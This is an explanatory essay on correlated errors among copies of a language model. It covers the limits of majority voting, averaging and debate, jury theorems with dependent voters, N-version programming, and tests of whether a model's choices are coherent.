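# Shared errors in copies of an AI model, and what voting and debate can do about them

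## Copies, ensembles and what it means for choices to be coherent

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Training fixes its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with access can then run the model as often as they like. Each run is a copy, with the same weights as every other run and differing only in its random sampling. Because a run takes little compute, developers often put one question to several copies and combine the answers. An ensemble combines answers from several runs of one model or from several different models. People mostly build ensembles to get more accurate answers. It is a separate question whether an ensemble also chooses more coherently than a single run, meaning that its answers to different questions fit together better.

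Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, found that lone ants switched their preference between two nest sites after encountering an unattractive decoy, while whole colonies did not. They concluded that a group can suppress its members' systematic errors as well as their random ones. This raised the question of whether other systems made of inconsistent parts also make coherent choices. However, a colony's choice is not simply a poll of its workers, because an ant in a colony may know only one of the sites, as *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* points out.

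Copies of a language model are much closer to a poll. They usually all get the same question, with all the options in it, and they share whatever biases training left. This suggests that voting removes random inconsistency but not the inconsistency the copies share, which can be tested.

### Why one model gives different answers to one question

A model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a score for each possible next token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high-scoring tokens. If a token has score z and the temperature is T, its probability is proportional to exp(z/T). If there are only two candidate tokens and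 their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one is drawn 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. An unusual draw early in an answer can change the rest of the answer.

At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt ought to produce the same answer every time, but in practice it often doesn't. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He asked one open model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The texts differed because computers round when they add, so the order of the additions slightly changes the sum. On a shared server, that order depends on how many other requests are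 being processed at the same time. With software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) distinguishes this numerical noise, which shifts the probabilities of tokens unpredictably, from temperature, which sharpens or flattens their distribution.

Slightly rephrasing a question can also push a model towards a different number or flip its choice between two items, as *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) notes. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave three models a fixed table of gene statistics and asked for a ranked top 20 in two slightly different wordings. The overlap between the resulting lists, measured by the Jaccard index (the number of items two lists share divided by the number that appear in either), was 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.74 for GPT-5.2 and 0.08 for Gemini 3. The comparison is imperfect because one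 wording stressed statistical significance and the other the size of the effect, and a careful human analyst might have read them as different requests.

Sampling noise changes from run to run, but a shift due to wording can be the same in every run that uses that wording. When it is, repeating the run will not reveal it, no matter how many times.

### What the copies share

Two copies of one model have identical weights, so they share their training data and their post-training, the later stage in which developers use human ratings and other signals to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. If the training text repeated a false belief, every copy starts with that belief.

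These common causes seem to affect models from different companies too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tended to be wrong on the same forecasting questions and in the same direction. It suggests overlapping training data, similar post-training and similar architecture as reasons, but does not separate their effects by experiment. The case is clearer for copies of a single model, because their training data, post-training and architecture are identical.

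*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) tested copies directly by running pairs of AI agents and recording when each one failed. Overall, the two agents in a pair had a strong tendency to fail together. This tendency also appeared when they worked in parallel and never saw each other's output. In another arrangement, the first agent handed its work to the second, so some of the shared failures could have come from the second agent building on bad work. The paper concludes that a second instance of the same model "buys almost no independent evidence".

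Descriptions of voting routinely call the samples independent, and they are independent once the model and prompt are fixed, because each is a fresh draw that has no influence on the next. Across a whole set of questions, though, the copies do well or badly on the same ones, because the same weights determine the odds for every copy. This is called error correlation, which means that voters are wrong together more often than their separate error rates would predict.

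### Three ways of combining copies

The simplest method is a majority vote. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) named it self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They prompt the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, sample many responses at a temperature above zero, and take the most frequent final answer, ignoring the reasoning. On a set of grade-school math problems, Google's PaLM-540B got 56.5% right with a single answer at temperature 0 and 74.4% with a vote over 40 samples.

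They also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to that chain of reasoning, adjusted for length. Accuracy hardly changed (74.1%), because the model gave its right and wrong chains about the same probability. The useful signal therefore came from how often each answer appeared.

Wang and colleagues supposed that a model's most frequent answer is likely to be right because correct reasoning, however varied, tends to reach the same answer, while mistakes scatter. The correct answer can then win a vote even if the model is wrong most of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right on 30% of samples. Out of 1,000 samples, 300 are correct, and if the other 700 are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, each of those gets only 70 votes. But if 400 of the 700 give the same wrong answer, that answer wins, and taking more samples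 makes its win more certain. A single run has a 30% chance of being right on that question, while a large vote has almost none. The guide's claim that accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples can't hold for questions like this one, because a large vote settles on the modal answer, the one the model gives most often, whether or not it is correct.

Voting also requires answers that can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two essays will almost never be identical, so Wang and colleagues restricted the method to problems with a fixed set of possible answers.

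When the answers are quantities or probabilities, the usual method is to average them. Suppose several copies estimate the length of a river. Each estimate is the true length plus a shared error b, called the systematic error or bias, plus a random error that differs from copy to copy. Averaging m estimates leaves b unchanged and divides the typical size of the random error by the square root of m. With a shared error of 80 km and a random spread of 50 km, the average of 25 copies has a random spread of 10 km and is still about 80 km off.

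In the third method, the copies read one another's answers. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) first had each copy answer alone. They then pasted the other copies' answers into each copy's prompt and asked for an updated response, repeating this for a set number of rounds, mostly with three copies and two rounds. One of their examples is a word problem about the total number of gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy correctly answered 595. The other answered 225, then 560 after reading the first copy's solution, and finally 595.

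A debate does not guarantee agreement. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) defines the output of a debate as the set of all last-round answers, so if the copies still differ, a vote or some other rule is needed to choose one. Du and colleagues found that their copies almost always converged, and called them "agreeable", perhaps as a result of post-training. Prompts that made the copies more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. In some debates, every copy began with a wrong answer and the group ended with the right one. A vote over the opening answers could not have done that, so the simple argument about random and shared error does not settle what debate can achieve.

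### Repeatability, accuracy and coherence

A model that answered "A" to everything would be perfectly repeatable, since the same question would always get the same answer. But it would score only 25% on a four-option exam with the answers evenly spread. Its choices would also be incoherent. Suppose it were offered drinks two at a time, with the first-named drink labelled A. It would pick tea from tea and coffee, coffee from coffee and juice, and juice from juice and tea, and no ranking of the three drinks fits those choices. A thousand copies of the model would vote unanimously every time and produce the same three choices.

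The example is a caricature, but real models can also give bad answers with perfect consistency. One of Riasat's tasks was to pick the top 20 genes from a borderline group, and each of the three models returned its own list unchanged in all ten runs. Gemini 3's list exactly matched the reference from a standard statistical program. GPT-5.2's list overlapped with the reference at a Jaccard index of 0.14, and Claude Opus 4.5's shared no genes with it. This is a single dataset, and the models have since been superseded, but one case is enough to show that ten identical answers need not be correct.

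Coherence and accuracy come apart as well, and in both directions. A forecaster who gives rain a 90% chance every day in a desert, and no rain 10%, is perfectly coherent and nearly always badly wrong. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, makes the general point: forecasts can be coherent but poorly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities do not match how often things happen, and they can also be well calibrated on many events yet incoherent. Andrews, an economist, adds that a fully coherent model might still have terrible beliefs and terrible goals. (Some machine-learning work uses "incoherence" for the share of a model's error that comes from random variation. That is error-incoherence, and it concerns repeatability.)

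### Three tests of coherence

The first test is that preferences contain no cycles. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea is open to a money pump. Starting with tea, they pay a cent to swap it for juice, another to swap the juice for coffee and a third to swap the coffee for tea, ending with the tea they started with and three cents less. If there is a strict choice for every pair and no cycle, the options form a single ranking. Economists have a version of this result for shopping data. Under Afriat's theorem, choices made at varying prices and budgets fit some utility function, a numerical score for how good each bundle of goods is, if and only if they contain no cycle of a certain kind. Andrews proposes applying the theorem to language models.

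Cycles can come from noise or from bias. Suppose a model leans towards tea over coffee, coffee over juice and tea over juice, but picks the other drink at random 20% of the time. One pass through the three pairs then produces a cycle 16% of the time. If 25 copies vote on each pair, that falls to less than one in a thousand. Voting makes no difference to the model that always answers "A", which produces its cycle every time. Real models fall somewhere between these two. Because their choices are partly random, researchers often test a looser condition on choice frequencies, called weak stochastic transitivity.

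The second test concerns probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of an agent that believes a statement S to degree 0.51 and also believes not-S to degree 0.51. The agent should then be willing to pay 51 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if S is true, and 51 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if S is false. Together the bets cost $1.02 and return exactly one dollar, so the agent loses two cents whether or not S is true. A set of bets with a guaranteed loss is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that no Dutch book exists against a set of stated probabilities if and only if some probability distribution could produce them all.

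The test is easy to run on a model because it doesn't require knowing whether S is true. It also shows how badly a model fails, which Andrews measures by the largest profit an opponent can guarantee per dollar staked. In this example, that is one cent. Averaging affects incoherence much as it affects the error in the river example. If the two probabilities add up to 1.06 in some copies and 0.94 in others, the totals can average out to 1. But if every copy leans towards 1.02, the average does too, and the opponent still makes a profit.

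The third test is whether the ranking stays the same however someone asks for it. A person who picks a seaside cottage over a city hotel, but would pay $900 for the hotel and only $700 for the cottage, has given two incompatible rankings, which is called a preference reversal. There are many more ways to question a language model. The question can ask for a choice or a number, or for the larger or the smaller item, and the order of the options and the wording can vary. Andrews proposes describing the same formal problem to a model in several ways and counting any conflict between the answers as a violation.

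This is the most contestable of the three tests, because somebody must first decide which questions count as the same. Andrews would require the model to be consistent only within a fixed role, such as weather forecaster, since it is not clear that answers given in different roles should agree. Riasat's two gene prompts show that even within one role, it can be hard to decide whether two questions are the same. An ordinary vote also helps least with this test, because every copy usually reads the same wording with the options in the same order.

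## Jury theorems and the independence they require

Getting the right answer has the oldest theory of the three goals. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, worked out when a majority of jurors is more likely to be right than one juror. People who poll several copies of a language model still appeal to his theorem, which requires jurors to err independently. Copies of a model meet that requirement on any single question but not across a set of questions, which limits how accurate even a very large vote can be.

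### Condorcet's theorem

Suppose an odd number n of voters choose between two answers, one of them right. Each voter is right with the same probability p, and whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is. The majority is right when at least (n+1)/2 of the voters are, which has probability

P(n) = the sum, for k from (n+1)/2 to n, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If p is 0.7, the majority is right 78.4% of the time with three voters, 92.2% with 11 and more than 99.9% with 101. Under Condorcet's theorem, which *Bridging Dependence* (2026) restates in modern form, P(n) rises with n and approaches 1 whenever p is above one half.

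Adding two voters to a panel changes the result only if the majority leads by a single vote and both new voters side with the minority. This corrects a wrong majority p/(1−p) times as often as it overturns a right one, where p is each voter's chance of being right. When p is 0.7, that ratio is 7 to 3, so each added pair makes the panel more accurate. When p is 0.4, it is 2 to 3, and each added pair makes the panel less accurate. A panel of 11 such voters has a correct majority 25% of the time, and a panel of 101 has one only 2% of the time.

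### Why jurors who never confer still err together

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* warns that secret voting does not make jurors' votes independent, even though it stops jurors from influencing one another. The jurors heard the same witnesses, share a language and habits of reasoning, and perhaps sat in the same hot room. Any of these common causes can push many of them toward the same verdict. If one juror is wrong, that is a sign that the evidence was misleading, which makes it more likely that the others are wrong too.

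Many modern versions of the theorem require only that votes be independent given the truth. Among trials of guilty defendants, knowing how one juror voted should not help predict another juror's vote, and the same should hold among trials of innocent defendants. This condition allows for the harmless agreement that arises because jurors are all responding to the same fact. It still fails if lying witnesses give some guilty defendants a convincing false alibi, because the jurors in those trials will tend to acquit together.

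*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) changes the independence assumption in Condorcet's jury theorem. In Condorcet's setting, each vote depends directly on the truth, as if every juror had observed the crime separately. In Dietrich and List's model, as in a courtroom, the truth gives rise to a shared body of evidence, and the votes depend on that evidence. The votes are independent given the evidence, but not given the truth alone. Dietrich and List proved that as the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

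Suppose the evidence points the right way in 90% of trials and each juror reads it correctly 80% of the time. A single juror is right in 74% of trials (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), and a huge jury in 90%. The extra jurors correct one another's misreadings but cannot correct for misleading evidence. Dietrich and List also concluded that this limit can make a conviction impossible to justify. If guilt and innocence were equally likely at the outset and conviction requires 95% certainty, no jury in this example can justify a conviction, even if it has ten thousand members and is unanimous.

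Jurors at least bring different minds to the same evidence, which copies of a language model do not.

### Theorems with weaker conditions

Some of Condorcet's other conditions are easy to relax. The voters need not be equally good. According to the encyclopedia, the majority in a very large panel is still almost certainly right if every voter's p exceeds one half by some fixed margin. However, accuracy may not rise steadily as the panel grows, because adding a weak voter to a strong panel can make it worse. There can also be more than two answers. List and Goodin showed in 2001 that the most popular answer is almost certain to be right with enough voters if each voter is more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one. This result applies to the model that is right on only 30% of samples but scatters its mistakes over ten wrong answers.

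Relaxing independence is harder, because independence conflicts with the requirement that voters be right more often than not. To make the votes independent, one has to hold fixed everything the voters share, including the lying witness. But in cases with a lying witness, most voters are probably wrong. In a theorem that Dietrich and Spiekermann published in 2013, p can vary from case to case. The theorem requires only that p be 0.6 at least as often as it is 0.4, 0.9 at least as often as 0.1, and so on for every such pair. Larger juries are then more reliable, but not infallible. As the jury grows, the share of cases the majority gets right approaches the share where p is above one half, plus half the share where p is exactly one half.

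A jury whose votes are correlated can do worse than a single juror. Correlation is 0 when votes are independent and 1 when they are always right or wrong together. *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments* (Kaniovski and Zaigraev, 2026) uses a model in which every pair of jurors has the same correlation and there is no dependence beyond the pairs. If three jurors are each right 70% of the time and vote independently, their majority is right 78.4% of the time. If the correlation is 0.5, the model gives only 65.8%, because when the correlated jurors split two to one, the dissenter is right more often than the pair. The model allows only weak correlation in large juries, so it suits small juries better.

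### Copies on one question and on many

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that the votes of copies on a single question with two possible answers are exactly independent, which is unlikely to be true of a human jury. Changing the prompt, the model version or the serving conditions between samples can break this independence, as can letting the copies read one another's answers, which they do in a debate.

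Even when the votes are independent, nobody can guarantee that p, the probability that a copy votes correctly, is above one half, and nobody can tell whether it is by looking at how evenly the copies split. Sasahara and colleagues note that the pattern of splits is symmetric around one half, so a panel with p at 0.4 splits 7–4 exactly as often as one with p at 0.6.

Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, considers a model answering a set of questions, each with its own p. The accuracy of an n-copy vote is the average of P(n) over the questions. As n grows, P(n) goes to 1 on every question with p above one half and to 0 on every question with p below it. The vote's accuracy therefore approaches the share of questions with p above one half, plus half the share with p exactly one half. This is the same limit as in the Dietrich and Spiekermann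 theorem.

Suppose p is 0.9 on 60% of the questions and 0.4 on the other 40%. One sample is right 70% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4), as is each juror in Condorcet's example, but adding voters has a different effect. The last column of the table gives repeatability, which here means the chance that two separate votes on the same question reach the same answer.

| Votes | Accuracy of independent voters, each right 70% of the time | Accuracy of the copies | Chance that two separate votes by copies agree |
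|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 72.4% | 78.5% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 72.2% | 81.6% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 69.8% | 85.1% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 60.8% | 98.4% |
| unlimited | 100% | 60.0% | 100% |

As votes are added, the accuracy of the copies rises slightly and then falls. On the easy questions, three votes already have a correct majority 97% of the time, so more votes can add little. On the hard ones, each further pair of votes keeps lowering accuracy long after the gains on the easy questions have run out. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) showed in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* that a mixture of easy and hard questions can produce this pattern, and derived a formula for the best number of samples. For this example the formula gives 3.65, and the best odd number is three.

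Repeatability improves with more samples. When there are two possible answers, the more likely one has a probability above one half, so by the theorem, adding samples makes a majority vote more likely to select it, whether or not it is correct. Going from one sample to 101 raises repeatability from 70% to 98% but lowers accuracy by nine points.

The example also fails the condition in the Dietrich and Spiekermann theorem, since p is 0.4 on many questions and 0.6 on none. If as many questions had p at 0.6 as at 0.4, adding voters would not lower overall accuracy.

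### How copies that are independent can be correlated

Votes can be independent on each question and still be correlated across all of them, because some questions are harder than others. In the example, each copy is right 90% of the time on the easy questions, which make up 60% of the total, and 40% of the time on the hard ones, so it is right 70% of the time overall. If two copies' votes on a randomly chosen question were independent, both would be right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. Instead, both are right 55% of the time (0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.16) and both wrong 15% of the time. If one copy is wrong, there is an 80% chance that the question is hard, which raises the chance that the other copy is wrong from 30% to 50%.

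Liu's formula for the error correlation is the variance of p across questions divided by μ(1−μ), where μ is the average of p. In the example, the variance is 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.7)² + 0.4 × (0.4 − 0.7)² = 0.06, and μ(1−μ) is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the correlation is about 0.29. The correlation would be 0 if p were the same on every question, and 1 if every p were 0 or 1, so that the copies always agreed.

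The correlation therefore depends on both the model and the set of questions. The same copies would have a correlation of zero on the easy questions alone, or on the hard ones alone. A correlation measured on one test may not hold on another with a different mix of difficulty.

Knowing the mix of easy and hard questions also makes a split vote informative. Suppose 11 copies split 7–4. Such an even split is very rare on an easy question, so the question is almost certainly hard, and the majority answer is right only 28% of the time. The minority's answer is then the better choice. But learning how p varies across the questions requires a set of similar questions with known answers.

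### What the effective number of votes measures

Researchers often express correlation as an effective number of votes. Put a randomly chosen question to n copies and record the share that answer correctly. That share varies from question to question. If the votes were independent, its variance would be μ(1−μ)/n. When each pair has correlation r, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n−1)r, a result that *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives in terms of the number of correct votes. The correlated panel has the same variance as a panel of

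n / (1 + (n−1)r)

independent voters. In the example, three copies count as 1.9 voters, 11 copies as 2.9 and 101 copies as 3.4. However large n becomes, the figure never exceeds 1/r, which is 3.5. Even a correlation of 0.1 is costly: as *Odds Law* (2026) notes, a thousand voters then count as about ten.

The estimated number of effective votes in a real panel can be very low. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine different models had about two. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) found a median error correlation close to 1, on a slightly different scale, between repeated samples of one model.

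The effective number describes the variance of an average, not the accuracy of a majority vote. Three independent voters who are each right 70% of the time have a correct majority 78% of the time, and five have one 84% of the time, so a reader who treats an effective number of 3.5 as a count of independent voters would expect an accuracy of around 80%. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* offers an approximation based on this reasoning, which treats the number of correct votes as following a bell curve. For an unlimited vote in the example, it gives 79%, but the true figure is 60%. The bell curve doesn't fit because, with many copies, the share of correct votes is always near 0.9 or near 0.4.

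Voting can raise accuracy on one set of questions and lower it on another, even when the average accuracy and the correlation are nearly the same for both. Suppose a model is always right on 40% of questions and right 51% of the time on the rest. A single sample is right 70.6% of the time, the correlation is 0.28, and an unlimited vote gets everything right. If the model is instead right 49% of the time on the rest, a single sample is right 69.4% of the time and the correlation is 0.29, but an unlimited vote is right on only 40% of the questions. Liu proved that these are the extremes. With an average of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.29, the accuracy of an unlimited vote can be anything from 40% to practically 100%. For a vote of three with the same average and correlation, the range is much narrower, from 70% to about 79%.

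Correlation by itself therefore does not cap accuracy. *Odds Law* states the general rule that shared causes cap a majority vote's accuracy only if they sometimes push p, the chance that a copy answers correctly, below one half, and otherwise only slow the rise in accuracy as copies are added. The slowing can be severe. On a question with p at 0.51, it takes nearly 7,000 copies to get a correct majority 95% of the time.

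### The same problem in software engineering

Engineers faced this problem with software in the 1970s and 1980s. Aircraft and other critical systems often carry duplicate hardware, so that if one component fails the others take over, and engineers wanted similar protection against software errors. Running the same program three times would not help, because each run would repeat any mistake in the code. Instead, several teams would each write a program to the same specification, and a computer would run all of the programs and take the majority output. This method is called N-version programming. The engineers hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently.

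In their NASA report *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why programs written by separate teams may not fail independently, even if the teams never speak to one another. Of all the programs competent teams might write, let θ(x) be the proportion that fail on input x. Two programs chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over inputs, the chance that both fail is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of θ. The programs therefore fail independently only if θ is the same on virtually every input, meaning that no input is harder than another. The same calculation applies to copies of a model, with questions in place of inputs and 1−p in place of θ.

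Eckhardt and Lee had no data on θ, so they tried plausible distributions. In one, about 99% of inputs caused no failures and the average failure rate was 2 in 10,000. A vote of five programs reduced that rate roughly a hundredfold, whereas the independence formula predicted a reduction of more than a hundred-thousandfold. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion took 17 programs, when independent failures would have required only five. They also constructed cases in which seven programs did better than any larger number, and others in which a single program did better than any vote. They proved that voting helps on average if each value of θ below 0.5 is at least as common as the matching value above it, such as 0.4 and 0.6. Dietrich and Spiekermann later placed essentially the same condition on juries.

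Knight and Leveson tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to one specification, for a simple anti-missile system that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and the tests differed between programs so that screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. In 1984 the researchers ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

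Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If failures were independent, these rates would imply about 127 inputs on which two or more programs failed together. There were 1,255, about 100 standard deviations more than expected, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

The students had not copied from one another, and the shared failures involved programs from both universities. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found affected more than one program. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round. Several forgot, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. When asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave very similar answers, which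 fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that some inputs are harder for everyone.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one fairly small program, written by students. Their result showed that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence formula predicts, not that it fails. Although the programs' errors were strongly correlated, no more than eight of the 27 ever failed on the same input, so a vote of all 27 would have been right on every one of the million inputs. A language model, by contrast, can easily answer a particular question wrong most of the time, and then a vote of its copies will probably be wrong too.

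## What a majority vote does to the coherence of choices

Jury theorems are about questions with right answers. Many of the questions that test coherence, such as whether tea is better than coffee, have no right answer, but the same mathematics applies if we replace the right answer with the option a copy picks more than half the time. If we know that option for every pair, we can tell whether the choices made by a very large vote will be coherent.

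### How a vote turns a leaning into a fixed choice

If each copy picks A over B more than half the time, a majority vote among an unlimited number of copies always picks A, whether each copy picks A 51% or 99% of the time.

Whether these fixed choices form a ranking depends on weak stochastic transitivity. Write p(A,B) for the probability that a copy picks A over B. The condition is that, for any three options,

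if p(A,B) ≥ ½ and p(B,C) ≥ ½, then p(A,C) ≥ ½.

This condition holds if and only if we can score the options so that, for any two options A and B, A scores at least as high as B exactly when copies pick A over B at least half the time. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) describes the condition as a ranking with possible ties. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025), which tests Llama models, expresses it in terms of utility.

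If no probability is exactly one half, an unlimited vote picks A over B exactly when p(A,B) is above one half. It therefore picks A over B, B over C and C over A exactly when p(A,B) and p(B,C) are above one half and p(A,C) is below it, which weak stochastic transitivity rules out. Because every pair has a winner, any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. The voted choices are therefore free of cycles if and only if weak stochastic transitivity holds.

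This equivalence fails when there are exact ties. A model that flips a fair coin on every pair satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, but its choices among three options form a cycle 25% of the time, and so do the majority choices of any odd number of copies. A model that always picks the first-named option can produce such ties in practice if each copy sees the options in a random order, because each option is then equally likely to come first.

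When a model answers with a single token, a majority vote over unlimited runs gives the same result as one run at temperature 0, because changing the temperature never changes which of two tokens is more likely. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) found substantial, systematic violations of transitivity in many of 20 models. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 2 hardly changed how often the models satisfied the weak transitivity condition. If a model reasons before it answers, the vote and the run at temperature 0 can differ, because the single chain of reasoning at temperature 0 may end in an answer that most sampled chains do not reach.

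### Noise, shared cycles and mixed rankings

A chooser with coherent preferences can still give varying answers. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) distinguishes two explanations. The chooser may have one ranking and make errors, or it may have several rankings and switch between them from one judgment to the next. A model might also lean towards a cycle, tending to choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Voting has very different effects in these cases, as the following three examples show. In all three, each answer comes from a fresh run that is given only one pair of options.

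Majority voting makes a model's choices coherent when its individual answers vary randomly around a consistent ranking. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time and A over C 80% of the time. If it answers each question once, its choices form the cycle "A over B, B over C, C over A" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.2 and the opposite cycle with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, for a total of 17%. A majority vote over an unlimited number of answers to each question always gives the ranking ABC.

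**A shared cyclic tendency.** Suppose a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 60% of the time. If it answers each question once, its choices form a cycle 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³). A majority vote over unlimited answers produces a cycle every time, because it removes the random variation that had been hiding it. Such a tendency could come from a rule for weighing several attributes. *Voting paradox with a single voter* points out that one person who compares risky options attribute by attribute can produce a cycle, just as an electorate can. For example, someone might always choose the flat that is better on at least two of price, size and location. If three flats rank A, B, C on price, B, C, A on size, and C, A, B on location, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

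**Mixed rankings.** A model draws one of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB at random for each question and answers from it. *Transitivity of Preferences*, by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, illustrates this with an academic adviser who always picks the nearer of two meeting places. The adviser teaches in a different building on each of three days, so the ranking by distance is ABC on one day, BCA on another and CAB on the third. Each day's ranking is coherent, but over the three days the adviser picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. This is Condorcet's paradox, which usually concerns voters who each have a ranking. A majority vote among an unlimited number of copies of such a model always produces a cycle. The vote would still cycle if each copy kept one ranking for all three questions, even though no copy would then contradict itself.

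The table gives the chance that the majority choices on the three pairs form a cycle.

| Votes on each pair | Noise around a ranking | Shared cyclic tendency | Mixed rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 28% | 33% |
| 5 | 7% | 35% | 50% |
| 25 | under 0.1% | 61% | 88% |
| 101 | practically 0% | 94% | 99.9% |
| unlimited | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Choice frequencies alone may not show whether a voted cycle comes from a cyclic tendency or from mixed rankings. Any ranking of three options agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so under a mixture of rankings the three probabilities can add up to at most 2. Regenwetter and colleagues write the same limit as p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C) ≤ 1. The 60% cycle adds up to 1.8, so a model could produce it by drawing evenly from ABC, BCA and CAB 60% of the time and evenly from all six rankings the other 40%. A cycle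 with 70% on each pair adds up to 2.1, so it could not come from rankings alone.

A majority vote can also produce a coherent ranking from incoherent judgments. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a second adviser, who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. A vote gives the ranking ABC. But no mixture of rankings fits these figures, because anyone who ranks A above B 90% of the time and B above C 90% of the time must rank A above C at least 80% of the time.

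A low rate of cycles in single answers also doesn't prove that a model has a ranking. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) showed that even random procedures for choosing among three options produce transitive choices fairly often. The model with the 60% cycle gives three compatible answers 72% of the time.

Real models show some evidence of mixed rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open models compare every pair of items in four sets of 50: jokes, people to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. For nearly every combination of model and set, noise around a single ranking could not explain the choices. Significant violations of the single-ranking explanation remained even among answers to one wording with the options in one order. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose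 to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

A statistical model that mixed up to five rankings often predicted held-out choices better than one with a single ranking. Sometimes the rankings seemed to reflect different values, and sometimes confusion about a fact. DeepSeek-R1 14B's most common ranking of American cities by population put Denver 41st, while two others put it third. (It is 19th.)

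These results do not show how often a vote would cycle, because the main test used a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. If p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least one half, p(A,C) must be at least as large as each of them. Choices with p(A,B) and p(B,C) at 90% and p(A,C) at 60% fail that test, but a vote still ranks A first, B second and C third. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that errors correlated across comparisons could look like several rankings, and that they have no independent evidence for the rankings they inferred.

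### The cost of near-ties

An unlimited vote is an idealisation, and how closely a real vote approaches it depends on how evenly the copies split. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, conclude that votes settle within a few dozen samples, but a near-tie takes far longer. If copies pick A with probability p, the number of votes needed for a 95% chance that the majority picks the more likely option is roughly

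n ≈ 2.7 × p(1 − p) / (p − ½)²

This gives about 15 votes when p is 70%, 65 when it is 60%, 270 when it is 55% and 6,800 when it is 51%. Halving the distance between p and 50% roughly quadruples the number of votes when p is close to 50%.

The same squared dependence appears in a bound that covers more than two answers. Let k be the number of possible answers and Δ the gap between the probabilities of the two most common ones. According to *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026), a vote of n independent samples fails to select the most common answer with probability at most (k − 1) × e^(−nΔ²/2). *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (Li and Long, 2026) uses a bound of the same form for cases where the most common answer is correct. For a 51–49 split, Δ is 0.02 and the bound requires about 15,000 votes, more than twice the number actually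 needed, because it has to hold in every case.

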